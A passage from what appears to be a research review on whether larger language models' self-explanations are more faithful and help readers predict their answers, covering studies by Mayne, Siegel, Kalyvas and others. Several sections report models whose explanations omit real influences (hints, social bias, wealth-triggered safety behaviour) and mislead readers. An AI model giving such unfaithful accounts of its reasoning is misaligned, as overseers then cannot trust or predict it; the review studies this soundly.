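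It is also unclear where the threshold lies. Explanations stop becoming more useful at 4 billion parameters in Gemma and at around 14 billion in Qwen, so the threshold isn't a fixed size. It isn't a fixed level of task accuracy either, because Qwen 3 4B is below its family's threshold even though it classified more records correctly than Gemma 3 4B (57.7% against 52.6%). Without a separate measure of capability, researchers can't use the threshold to predict how useful another model's explanations will be. There is good evidence that explanations from the smallest Qwen and Gemma models help readers less on these tasks. The claim that further growth stops helping is less certain, because it depends on two families, five readers and proprietary models of unknown size.

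### Explanations borrowed from another family

A larger model's explanation might help readers predict the model because it describes what that model does, or because it gives any reader useful information about the task. To separate these possibilities, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer to the same question. The readers came from neither model's family. For this test, they used the top three models from each family, except for Gemini, where they used both models.

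| Family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with other families' explanations | Advantage in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, a model's own explanations helped readers predict its answers more than another model's explanations did, and all five differences are statistically significant. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee in an entry-level sales job would leave soon. GPT-5.2 stressed that she was new to the company, while Claude stressed her low salary given her age and education. When the record was changed to give her three to five years at the company and a postgraduate degree, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Claude still predicted that she would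 leave. All five readers predicted each model's new answer correctly when they saw its own explanation and incorrectly when they saw the other model's.

But such cases account for only a small part of the total benefit. Explanations from models in other families achieved 88% to 95% of the NSG of a model's own explanations. Most of the benefit may come from general information about the task, as it may have in Hong and Roth's experiment with Wikipedia passages. Or the models may use similar criteria, so that one model's explanation is fairly accurate about another. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because it only shows what a reader can predict.

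The results from Mayne and colleagues also don't establish that larger models know more about their own decisions. Models with higher NSG tended to have a larger advantage from their own explanations (a rank correlation of 0.66). But the advantage is a model's NSG minus its score with borrowed explanations, so chance errors that raise the NSG also raise the advantage. When they included every model instead of the top three, Qwen's advantage grew from 3.0 to 4.0 points and Gemma's shrank from 1.7 to 0.8. These changes are hard to interpret because the borrowed explanations now came from weaker models too.

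The amount of reasoning made no clear difference to the advantage of a model's own explanations. For GPT-5.2, the advantage was largest with reasoning off (8.9 points, with a wide margin of error), while for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was smallest with reasoning off (3.4 points). The Gemma models, which don't reason before answering, also had an advantage, so access to a hidden chain of reasoning can't fully explain it.

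### Misleading explanations and differences between datasets

An average gain can hide explanations that mislead readers. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation *highly misleading* if all five readers predict the wrong answer after seeing it. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, giving her executive job as the main reason. Its explanation mentioned neither her race nor her marital status. When the record described a black, divorced woman with the same job, the model predicted that she earned less, and all five readers failed to predict that answer.

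This happened about half as often with the largest open models as with the smallest. The rate fell from 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 7.4% for Qwen 3 32B, and from 12.9% for Gemma 3 1B to 6.2% for Gemma 3 27B. Among the proprietary models that Mayne and colleagues list, the rate ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 8.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Higher-tier models were not consistently better, since Claude Opus did better than Haiku but Gemini Pro (7.8%) did worse than Flash.

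"Misleading" is slightly too strong for some of these cases, because readers might have made the same wrong prediction without the explanation. Still, the errors are far from independent. If five readers each made mistakes on a random 20% of inputs, all five would be wrong together on about 0.03%. A rate of 6% to 8% means that every reader gets some of the same inputs wrong, and adding more model readers would not reveal these errors.

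The benefit also depended heavily on the dataset. Average NSG was 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on Moral Machines, where explanations from the two smallest Qwen models and all four Gemma models made readers significantly less accurate. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on Moral Machines but averaged 33.7% across all the datasets. A model large enough to explain medical predictions well could still explain moral choices poorly. The differences between families also depended on the task, since the larger Qwen models did not have significantly negative scores on Moral Machines.

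### Newer models and other kinds of task

There are fewer results for models released since early 2026, and for tasks that don't use database records. Mayne and colleagues tested two of their models on one task without database records, the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ). It consists of short passages about two people or groups, each followed by a question the passage doesn't answer. For example, a passage might mention a woman in a wheelchair and a woman with blonde hair, then ask which of them knew the material she was presenting. The model can choose either person or say that it can't tell. NSG was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, far below their averages on the main datasets.

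In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) tested newer versions of both families on BBQ. NSG was 0.6% for Qwen3.5-9B, 5.4% for Qwen3.5-27B and 10.2% for Gemma-4-12B. The larger Qwen model scored higher, but the two Qwen models' intervals overlap (−2% to 4% for the 9B model and 0% to 11% for the 27B model). The sample had only 100 questions, and the only reader was Qwen3.5-27B, which was also one of the targets. The older models also scored low on this benchmark, so these scores don't show that newer models explain themselves less well.

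In a second test, the questions contained a hint, such as a remark that the user liked a particular answer. Explanations from Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B had NSG scores of −8.3% and −19.0%, though only Gemma's was clearly below zero. Luo and colleagues had selected questions on which the hint changed the model's answer (100 for Qwen and 86 for Gemma), so explanations that left out the hint were likely to mislead the reader. The negative scores therefore come from a difficult case and don't measure how well the models' usual explanations work. Gemma scored higher than Qwen on BBQ but lower on the questions with hints.

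The way an experimenter questions the model can matter more than its size. Luo and colleagues removed from each BBQ question the details that the model's explanation had not mentioned, then had the model split the remaining question into smaller ones and answer them separately. NSG rose from 0.6% to 13.0% for the 9B Qwen model and from 5.4% to 18.0% for the 27B model. Both increases are larger than the 4.8-point difference between the two sizes under ordinary questioning. However, the method changes the model's answers as well as its explanations, so it shows how to make a model more predictable but doesn't measure how well the model explains its usual behaviour.

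Two other studies compared models that differed much more in size and found no benefit from the larger model. *Would this change your answer?* tested explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Without special training, neither Qwen3-8B nor Qwen3.5-397B-A17B wrote explanations that improved the predictions of any of five reader models, which ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Hase and Potts found that, before training, Qwen 3 models with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters scored the same on whether their reasoning revealed the influence of a cue. Because neither model's explanations helped readers in the first study, it can't show whether size makes helpful explanations more effective. Neither study used human readers or ordinary classification tasks, and the larger models are mixture-of-experts models, which complicates any comparison by parameter count.

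Families also differ when size is nearly constant. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, by Hong and Roth, tested three target models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Reasoning written before the answer helped the reader most for Llama and least for Mistral, while explanations written afterwards helped most for Qwen. The differences in the second ranking are less than two points, but the change in order is a reason not to rank families by a single type of explanation. The study used one size per family, a question-answering task and models as readers.

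No comparable scores appear to exist for the proprietary models released since Mayne and colleagues ran their experiments in January 2026. There also seems to be no study in which people predict how models that vary in both size and family label ordinary texts. The human readers in Hong and Roth's study of yes-or-no questions saw explanations only from GPT-4. Poché and colleagues found that language models may solve a classification task without using the explanations, so results from language models reading records may not carry over to people reading reviews.

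A human study could feasibly test part of the Qwen trend. Explanations from the largest Qwen model raised the model readers' accuracy by 10.3 percentage points, and those from the smallest raised it by 3.8. If the gains differed by as much for people, detecting the difference 80% of the time would take about 1,500 independent predictions for each model with explanations and the same number without. At one minute each, those 6,000 predictions would take 100 hours. Testing whether the benefit levels off would be much harder, because the gains for the 14B and 32B models differ by only 1.1 points. Detecting that difference would take nearly 50,000 predictions in each of the four groups.

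## What faithfulness tests say about size

Much of the evidence on size comes from tests without readers. The experimenter changes a text, reruns the target model and checks whether the model's explanation fits the result. For example, if the explanation gives the low star rating as the reason for labeling the sports-film review negative, the experimenter can raise the rating and see whether the label changes. Because nobody has to predict the model's labels, these tests can cover far more models than studies with readers do.

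A model can do well on such a test and still be no easier to predict. Readers benefit only if they can work out a label from the explanation, and knowing that a word mattered may not be enough. Hase and Bansal's users could see that "bittersweet" led to a positive label, but not what the label would be without it. Readers also gain nothing from a faithful explanation of a decision they would have predicted anyway. The changes made in the test also have to be similar to the ones whose effects readers must predict. Doi and colleagues' training generally made explanations more faithful, but they left open whether it also made the models easier to simulate.

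### Whether the explanation mentions the word that mattered

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of this kind, covering 75 models from 13 families. It tests seven proprietary models and two versions of 34 open models, one with pretraining alone and one also tuned to follow instructions. The open models have 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, except for one with 110 billion. The tasks are natural language inference, multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and deciding which of two sentences defies common sense.

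The test has four steps:

1. The model labels a text and explains its label.
2. A program inserts a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb. A language model rates how natural the results sound, and the experimenters keep the top 5%.
3. In a fresh conversation, the model labels and explains the changed text.
4. The insertion has *impact* if the label changed, and it has a *mention* if the new explanation contains the inserted word.

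In one example, Qwen2.5-72B was told that a teacher was warning her students about their behaviour in a museum. Asked whether this implied or contradicted the sentence "A teacher is trying to have her class enjoy a field trip", it answered "neither". When the program changed "enjoy" to "exultantly enjoy", the model switched to "contradiction" and used the word "exultantly" in its explanation, so the insertion had both impact and a mention. In another example, a man sweeps the ground while someone enters a building, and the model must judge whether the man is outdoors. Calling the building "greyish", which a person would hardly expect to matter, changed the label from "neither" to "implication", but the explanation cited only the sweeping.

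The original version of the test measured only how many of the insertions with impact the explanations mentioned, so a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole input as its explanation. Siegel and colleagues instead use the correlation between impact and mention over all the insertions, 20,000 for each task. A model that repeats everything gets no credit, because it mentions the irrelevant words as often as the relevant ones. Cheah and colleagues later used this score to measure the effect of training.

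### Why correlation favours short explanations

Random adjectives and adverbs seldom change a label. In the task about sentences that defy common sense, only 1.4% of them changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer. A longer explanation repeats more of the input, so it mentions more of the words that changed the label, but also many more that didn't. When almost none of the words change the label, mentions of words that had no effect largely determine the correlation.

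In an invented example, an experimenter tests a model with 10,000 insertions, and 140 of them change its label. The experimenter asks the model for short explanations and then for long ones.

| | Short explanations | Long explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of the 140 words with impact | 56 (40%) | 112 (80%) |
| Mentions of the 9,860 words without impact | 493 (5%) | 2,958 (30%) |
| Correlation | 0.18 | 0.13 |
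| Correlation if half of all insertions had impact | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The short explanations have the higher correlation, although they leave out most of the words that changed the label. If half of the insertions had changed the label and the model had mentioned words at the same rates, the long explanations would have the higher correlation. The ranking therefore depends on how often the randomly inserted words change the label.

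The same thing happened with real models. Qwen2.5-72B scored higher when Siegel and colleagues asked for concise explanations than when they asked for comprehensive ones. Length also seems to explain some differences between the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of the open models. The pretrained versions imitated the human-written explanations in their prompts, including their length. The versions that wrote shorter explanations scored higher, and these were the pretrained ones on sentence pairs and the instruction-tuned ones on multiple-choice questions. If larger models in some family tend to write longer explanations, a correlation-based score could make them look less faithful for that reason alone.

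Siegel and colleagues' solution is a score called *F-AUROC*. The F stands for faithfulness, and AUROC is a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. The experimenter asks for explanations at five levels of detail, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", including one level with no instruction about length. For each level, the experimenter calculates the share of words with impact that the explanations mention and the share of words without impact that they mention. Each level then gives one point on a graph, with the first share on the vertical axis and the second on the horizontal axis. A line along the outer edge of the points runs from the corner where the model mentions nothing to the corner where it mentions everything, and F-AUROC is the area under this line. The score is 0.5 if mentions are unrelated to impact and 1 if the model can mention every word with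 impact and no others.

Each share is calculated within its own group of words, so F-AUROC does not depend on how rare the influential words are. In the invented example, the two points give an F-AUROC of 0.79 whether 1.4% or 50% of the insertions have impact.

F-AUROC depends on how well a model follows instructions about length. The invented model would score 0.68 if it ignored them and always wrote its short explanations, and 0.75 if it always wrote its long ones. Siegel and colleagues designed the metric this way because they want a model that can vary its level of detail to rank above one that can't. But a reader usually sees only one explanation, and doesn't benefit from the model's ability to write four others. Larger models tend to follow instructions better, which could account for part of any rise in F-AUROC with size.

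Mentioning more words is unlikely to account for all of the improvement with size. Within each family, larger models had higher F-AUROC, and the correlation scores improved with size too. In the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models mentioned more of the influential words at the same rate of needless mentions. All the scores also rose with task accuracy, and F-AUROC followed it most closely.

Siegel and colleagues are cautious about what this means, because their tasks are "natural" ones in which there is little reason for a good model to decide differently from a person. Such a model may have learned to give the reasons people find plausible, which on these tasks are often the true ones. Its explanation would then be faithful even if the model had no access to how it decided. The explanation would also be of little use to readers, who could have thought of the same reason themselves. Siegel and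 colleagues suggest testing tasks that can reasonably be solved in several ways, to see whether models' explanations match the method they used.

The timing of the explanation also limits what the test can show about readers. The model explains the text *after* the insertion, so it can mention "exultantly". In counterfactual simulation, the reader has only the explanation of the original text and must predict how a new word will affect the classification. A model could be good at pointing to influential words it has just read but poor at stating a rule that covers the next text. The scoring is also crude, because a computer search for the inserted word misses synonyms and counts a mention even when the explanation calls the word irrelevant.

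### Editing a text to flip the label

Kalyvas and colleagues used a test that is closer to what a reader needs, because the explanation has to identify what would change the model's label. They adapted it from *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024), which found that results varied with the type of explanation, the model and the task. The model labels a text, edits it as little as possible to try to change its own label, and then labels the edited text. The edit counts as a faithful explanation if the label changes.

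The study covered film reviews and sentence pairs, each with two possible labels. The table shows the percentage of edits that flipped the label under the most basic of three prompts.

| Model | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 3.0 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3 3B | 43.7 | 20.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.9 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 16.6 | 52.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 21.6 | 55.4 |
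| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.8 | 80.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 80.9 | 84.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 92.0 | 94.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 94.0 | 93.7 |

Over both tasks and all three prompts, the rank correlation between size and success was 0.87. Each doubling in size was associated with a rise of 11.9 percentage points in success (95% interval 9.2 to 14.7). That interval is probably too narrow, because the 60 averages behind it come from only ten models, and Kalyvas and colleagues call the analysis descriptive. The rise was also very uneven. On film reviews, Llama improved by 77 points over the three doublings from 1 to 8 billion parameters, and by 2.5 points over roughly three more doublings to 70 billion. Mayne and colleagues also found that the gains in NSG in Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 came mostly among the smaller models.

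The wording of the request matters about as much as a doubling in size. When the models edited the text in the same conversation in which they had first labelled it, the 8B Llama model's success on film reviews rose from 79.9% to 96.5%, while the 72B Qwen model's fell from 94.0% to 84.9%. In a third version, the model first listed the words responsible for its label and then changed only those. The edits were usually smaller and overlapped more with the passages people had marked as evidence, but they did not reliably flip more labels, so explanations can look more human without being more faithful.

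Larger models' edits also overlapped more with the passages people had marked, by 3.2 percentage points per doubling. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own labels. But larger models may just be better at writing text with the opposite label. In the example given with the prompts, "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". Nearly any classifier would call the new sentence positive, so readers learn nothing specific to this model from the edit.

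Changing more text alone does not explain the larger models' success. With the basic prompt, the 1B Llama model rewrote about half of each film review, measured by the number of edits, and almost never flipped its label. The 70B model changed about an eighth and usually flipped the label. An even smaller edit might have been enough, but nobody can check every possible rewording of a review to find out.

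### How large the edits need to be

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, made that search possible by using simple records. In one task, the model had to say whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, given only its area and its number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Two other tasks were to predict income and heart disease. The experimenters ran each model on every possible combination of feature values, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task, so they knew which records would change the label and which of those was nearest to the original.

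The study covered seven models, from Gemma 2 27B to OpenAI's o3. When asked only for a change that would flip the label, the models nearly always found one, but it was usually much larger than necessary. o3 succeeded every time on all three tasks. On house prices, its changes exceeded the smallest successful change by an average of 42% of the greatest distance between any two records. When asked to turn a cheaper house into one above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset, which had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, 46% of the time.

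When the experimenters asked for the smallest change that would work, the models made changes that were too small. On the income task, average success fell from 97.1% to 36.3%. Across all tasks, the models found the smallest successful change in only 14.9% of cases, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

A suggested change can be too large or too small to help readers predict the model's answers. Readers who learn that the model would put a 10,000-square-foot house above the limit still can't guess its answer for one of 4,000 square feet. A change that is too small is worse, because readers will expect a new label and the model will keep the old one. Explanations collected under the specimen protocol could have either fault, since they also suggest changes. The experimenter can check by making the suggested change and running the model again.

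The same study ruled out some simple causes of failure. The reasoning models could nearly always tell which of four records was closest to a given one, so they understood the instruction to make a small change. Random variation in the answers didn't explain the failures either. When the experimenters reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed changes failed under every wording. In 30 samples of its reasoning, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 never tried to predict its own answer to the changed record. Telling it to do so raised its success only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues suggest that ordinary training doesn't reward models for learning to predict their own behavior.

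The models' general ability had no clear relationship to their success in this study. This is consistent with the trend in the Llama and Qwen models, since most of that trend lies below 8 billion parameters and the smallest model here has 27 billion. The results also show that a model can flip its label almost every time without being able to identify where the label would change.

### Studies in which larger models did no better

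The older and weaker model had the highest faithfulness scores in *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), which tested whole concepts instead of single words. GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question, such as a person's wealth, and rewrote the question with one concept removed or, in some cases, swapped between two people. Each target model answered every version 50 times. The score is the correlation between how much a concept affected the model's answers and how often the model's explanations implied that the concept mattered.

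The table gives the scores with 90% intervals for questions adapted from BBQ (a benchmark of ambiguous questions about two people) and for medical exam questions.

| Model | BBQ | Medical exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42–1.00) | 0.50 (0.18–0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24–0.86) | 0.34 (0.05–0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28–0.91) | 0.30 (0.01–0.59) |

This study does not clearly show that faithfulness falls with size, although Mayne and colleagues cite it as a case in which it does. The intervals overlap heavily, each task had only 30 questions, and the developers have not published the models' sizes.

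Individual answers suggest a possible reason for the reversal on BBQ. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale, and the low-income man asks for help with measurements. Asked who is generally incompetent, all three models almost always declined to choose. The two GPT models explained that the situation was ambiguous, but when the experimenters removed the references to wealth, both often chose the man who had asked for help. Mentioning wealth had apparently prompted safety behavior that the explanations left out. Matton and colleagues found this pattern more often in GPT-4o, while GPT-3.5's explanations more often left out the influence of social bias. A reader who believed the explanation would expect the models to decline even when wealth wasn't mentioned, and would often be wrong.

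Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, compared several tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks. They also introduced CC-SHAP, a score that needs no edited texts. It estimates how much each input word contributed to the label and to the explanation, then measures how well the two patterns match on a scale from −1 to 1. On sentence pairs, the score rose slightly from the 7B to the 13B Llama 2 chat model (0.13 to 0.15) and fell from the 7B to the 40B Falcon chat model (0.16 to 0.01). Across all the tests, they could neither detect a relationship with size nor rule one out.

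The study could easily have missed an effect of model size. The larger Llama model is less than twice the size of the smaller one, and each task had 100 examples, so a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

The tests also gave conflicting results. On the sentence pairs, the base version of Llama 2 7B passed from 1% to 65% of the time, depending on the test. GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, passed every case of a test that adds a misleading hint, because it did not react to the hint. A test that models can pass by ignoring the input can hide an improvement with size or even make it look like a decline.

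Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of these tests measures faithfulness, because a model's answers and explanations can be consistent even if different internal processes produce them. This objection is serious for anyone who wants to know how a model works, but it matters less for prediction, since a reader only needs the explanation to match what the model does.

An older study, *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues, 2024), measured faithfulness and plausibility separately. It used four sizes of DeBERTaV3, a small language model, with 22 to 304 million parameters. The explanations were lists of the most influential words, produced by LIME rather than by the models themselves. In the faithfulness test, deleting the listed words lowered the largest model's confidence in its label more than the smallest model's (by 0.78 against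 0.73 on sentence pairs, and by 0.39 against 0.30 on multiple-choice questions). Plausibility, measured by overlap with words that people had marked, did not improve with size. It went from 0.28 to 0.26 on the sentence pairs and stayed at 0.23 on the questions.

By these measures, larger models' explanations were somewhat more faithful but no more plausible. Heyen and colleagues doubt the gain in faithfulness, because deleting words from two unrelated sentences often leaves two unrelated sentences, whether or not the words mattered. The models also differed little in ability, with the largest only 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the smallest on sentence pairs.

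### Why the results disagree

The range of sizes tested explains much of why some studies find a clear trend and others don't. Siegel and colleagues and Kalyvas and colleagues found clear trends in model families that span five to seven doublings in size and whose smallest models have at most 1 or 2 billion parameters. Some of the smallest models could hardly do the tasks, and in Siegel and colleagues' experiment they often failed to answer in the required format. Studies that start at 7 or 27 billion parameters leave out the range in which explanations improve most.

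Mixing model families can also hide a trend. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared 12 reasoning models from several developers and found that the number of parameters used per word explained only 7% of the variation in the faithfulness of their reasoning. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, scored 56.3% and 81.0%. When models of the same size differ that much, a moderate improvement with size within each family would be hard to see. But differences between families can't explain every null result, since Hase and Potts found no advantage for a 235-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model over a 4-billion-parameter one before training.

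That experiment used hints, which suggests that the tasks are another cause. The positive trends come from sentiment, inference and common-sense tasks, where the real reason for a label is usually one that people would accept. Questions that involve social bias or hints bring out influences that a model might not recognise, or that its training discourages it from admitting. A more capable model may explain ordinary decisions better and still leave these influences out.

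The tests also demand different skills. Flipping a label takes some writing skill, and F-AUROC depends partly on control over length. Both skills should improve with size, whether or not the model has more information about its own decisions. Sun points out that every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, so conclusions can change with the task and the model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests don't suit self-explanations at all, partly because the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input.

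One way to judge faithfulness tests is to try them on explanations whose faithfulness is already known. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) edits facts stored inside a model so that one explanation of an answer becomes faithful and another unfaithful, then checks which one the test scores higher.

The positive results are the most relevant to ordinary text classification because they come from the most similar tasks. But readers need explanations least on these tasks, as Poché and colleagues' results on film reviews showed. A larger model that can show exactly which phrase makes an obviously negative review negative will score higher on faithfulness without making readers' predictions more accurate.

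An experimenter could measure how much carries over by using the same explanations in both tests. The experimenter would first test the changes that the models suggest under the specimen protocol, then compare how well readers predict the separate, fixed set of changed reviews when a model's suggestion was right and when it was wrong. If readers do equally well in both cases, a higher flip rate in larger models is not evidence that their explanations help readers more.
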